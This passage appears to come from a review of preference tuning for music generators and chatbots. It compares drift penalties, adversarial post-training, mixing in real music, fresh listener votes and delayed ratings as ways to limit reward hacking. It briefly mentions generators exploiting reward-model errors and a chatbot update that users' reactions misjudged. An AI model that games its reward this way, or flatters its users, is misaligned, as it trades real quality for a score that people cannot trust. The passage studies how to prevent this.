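Limits on drift should reduce unknown biases as well as known ones, as the reverb example shows. MusicRL used a drift penalty throughout, but its main results don't include a listening test comparing versions with and without the penalty. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes another kind of limit for live accompaniment, in which a second model learns to recognise generated music and the generator is rewarded when its music passes as real. Either kind of limit can also hold back good changes, since in the study by Ziv and colleagues,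 listeners liked the tuned generators that had moved furthest from real music.

Mixing real music into the training data is a milder limit. In TuneJury's companion project, Kim and colleagues mixed 64 generated clips, selected for predicted preference and prompt match, into about 535,000 real ones. A short final stage used only the selected clips. The predicted vote rose from 0.028 to 0.524, while the distance from real music fell slightly. This result looks much better than that of the repeated rounds on 90 clips, but the two projects differed in other ways, and this one had no listening test either.

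As a generator changes, it makes clips unlike those the reward model learned from. New votes would expose the reward model's errors on these clips, as they did when TuneJury scored newer generators. They don't guarantee steady progress, though. Shin and colleagues collected new votes in every round, and preference rose in the second round but fell in the third. New votes are most valuable as a check. A developer can save several versions during training, ask listeners to compare each with the original, and stop when the actual share of votes stops rising, regardless of the predicted share.

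New votes can't correct a bias that the voters have. OpenAI's trial collected new reactions to the actual update from real users, and those reactions were misleading.

Delayed ratings might help with this, but none of the work discussed here has tested them as a training signal. A developer could ask people to rate a chatbot's advice straight away and again two weeks later, then train one copy of the model on each set of ratings. New users, assigned at random, would use one copy for a month and report how the advice turned out. Some people won't reply the second time, so the developer should train both copies only on conversations rated both times. Otherwise the copies could differ because of who replied rather than when they were asked.
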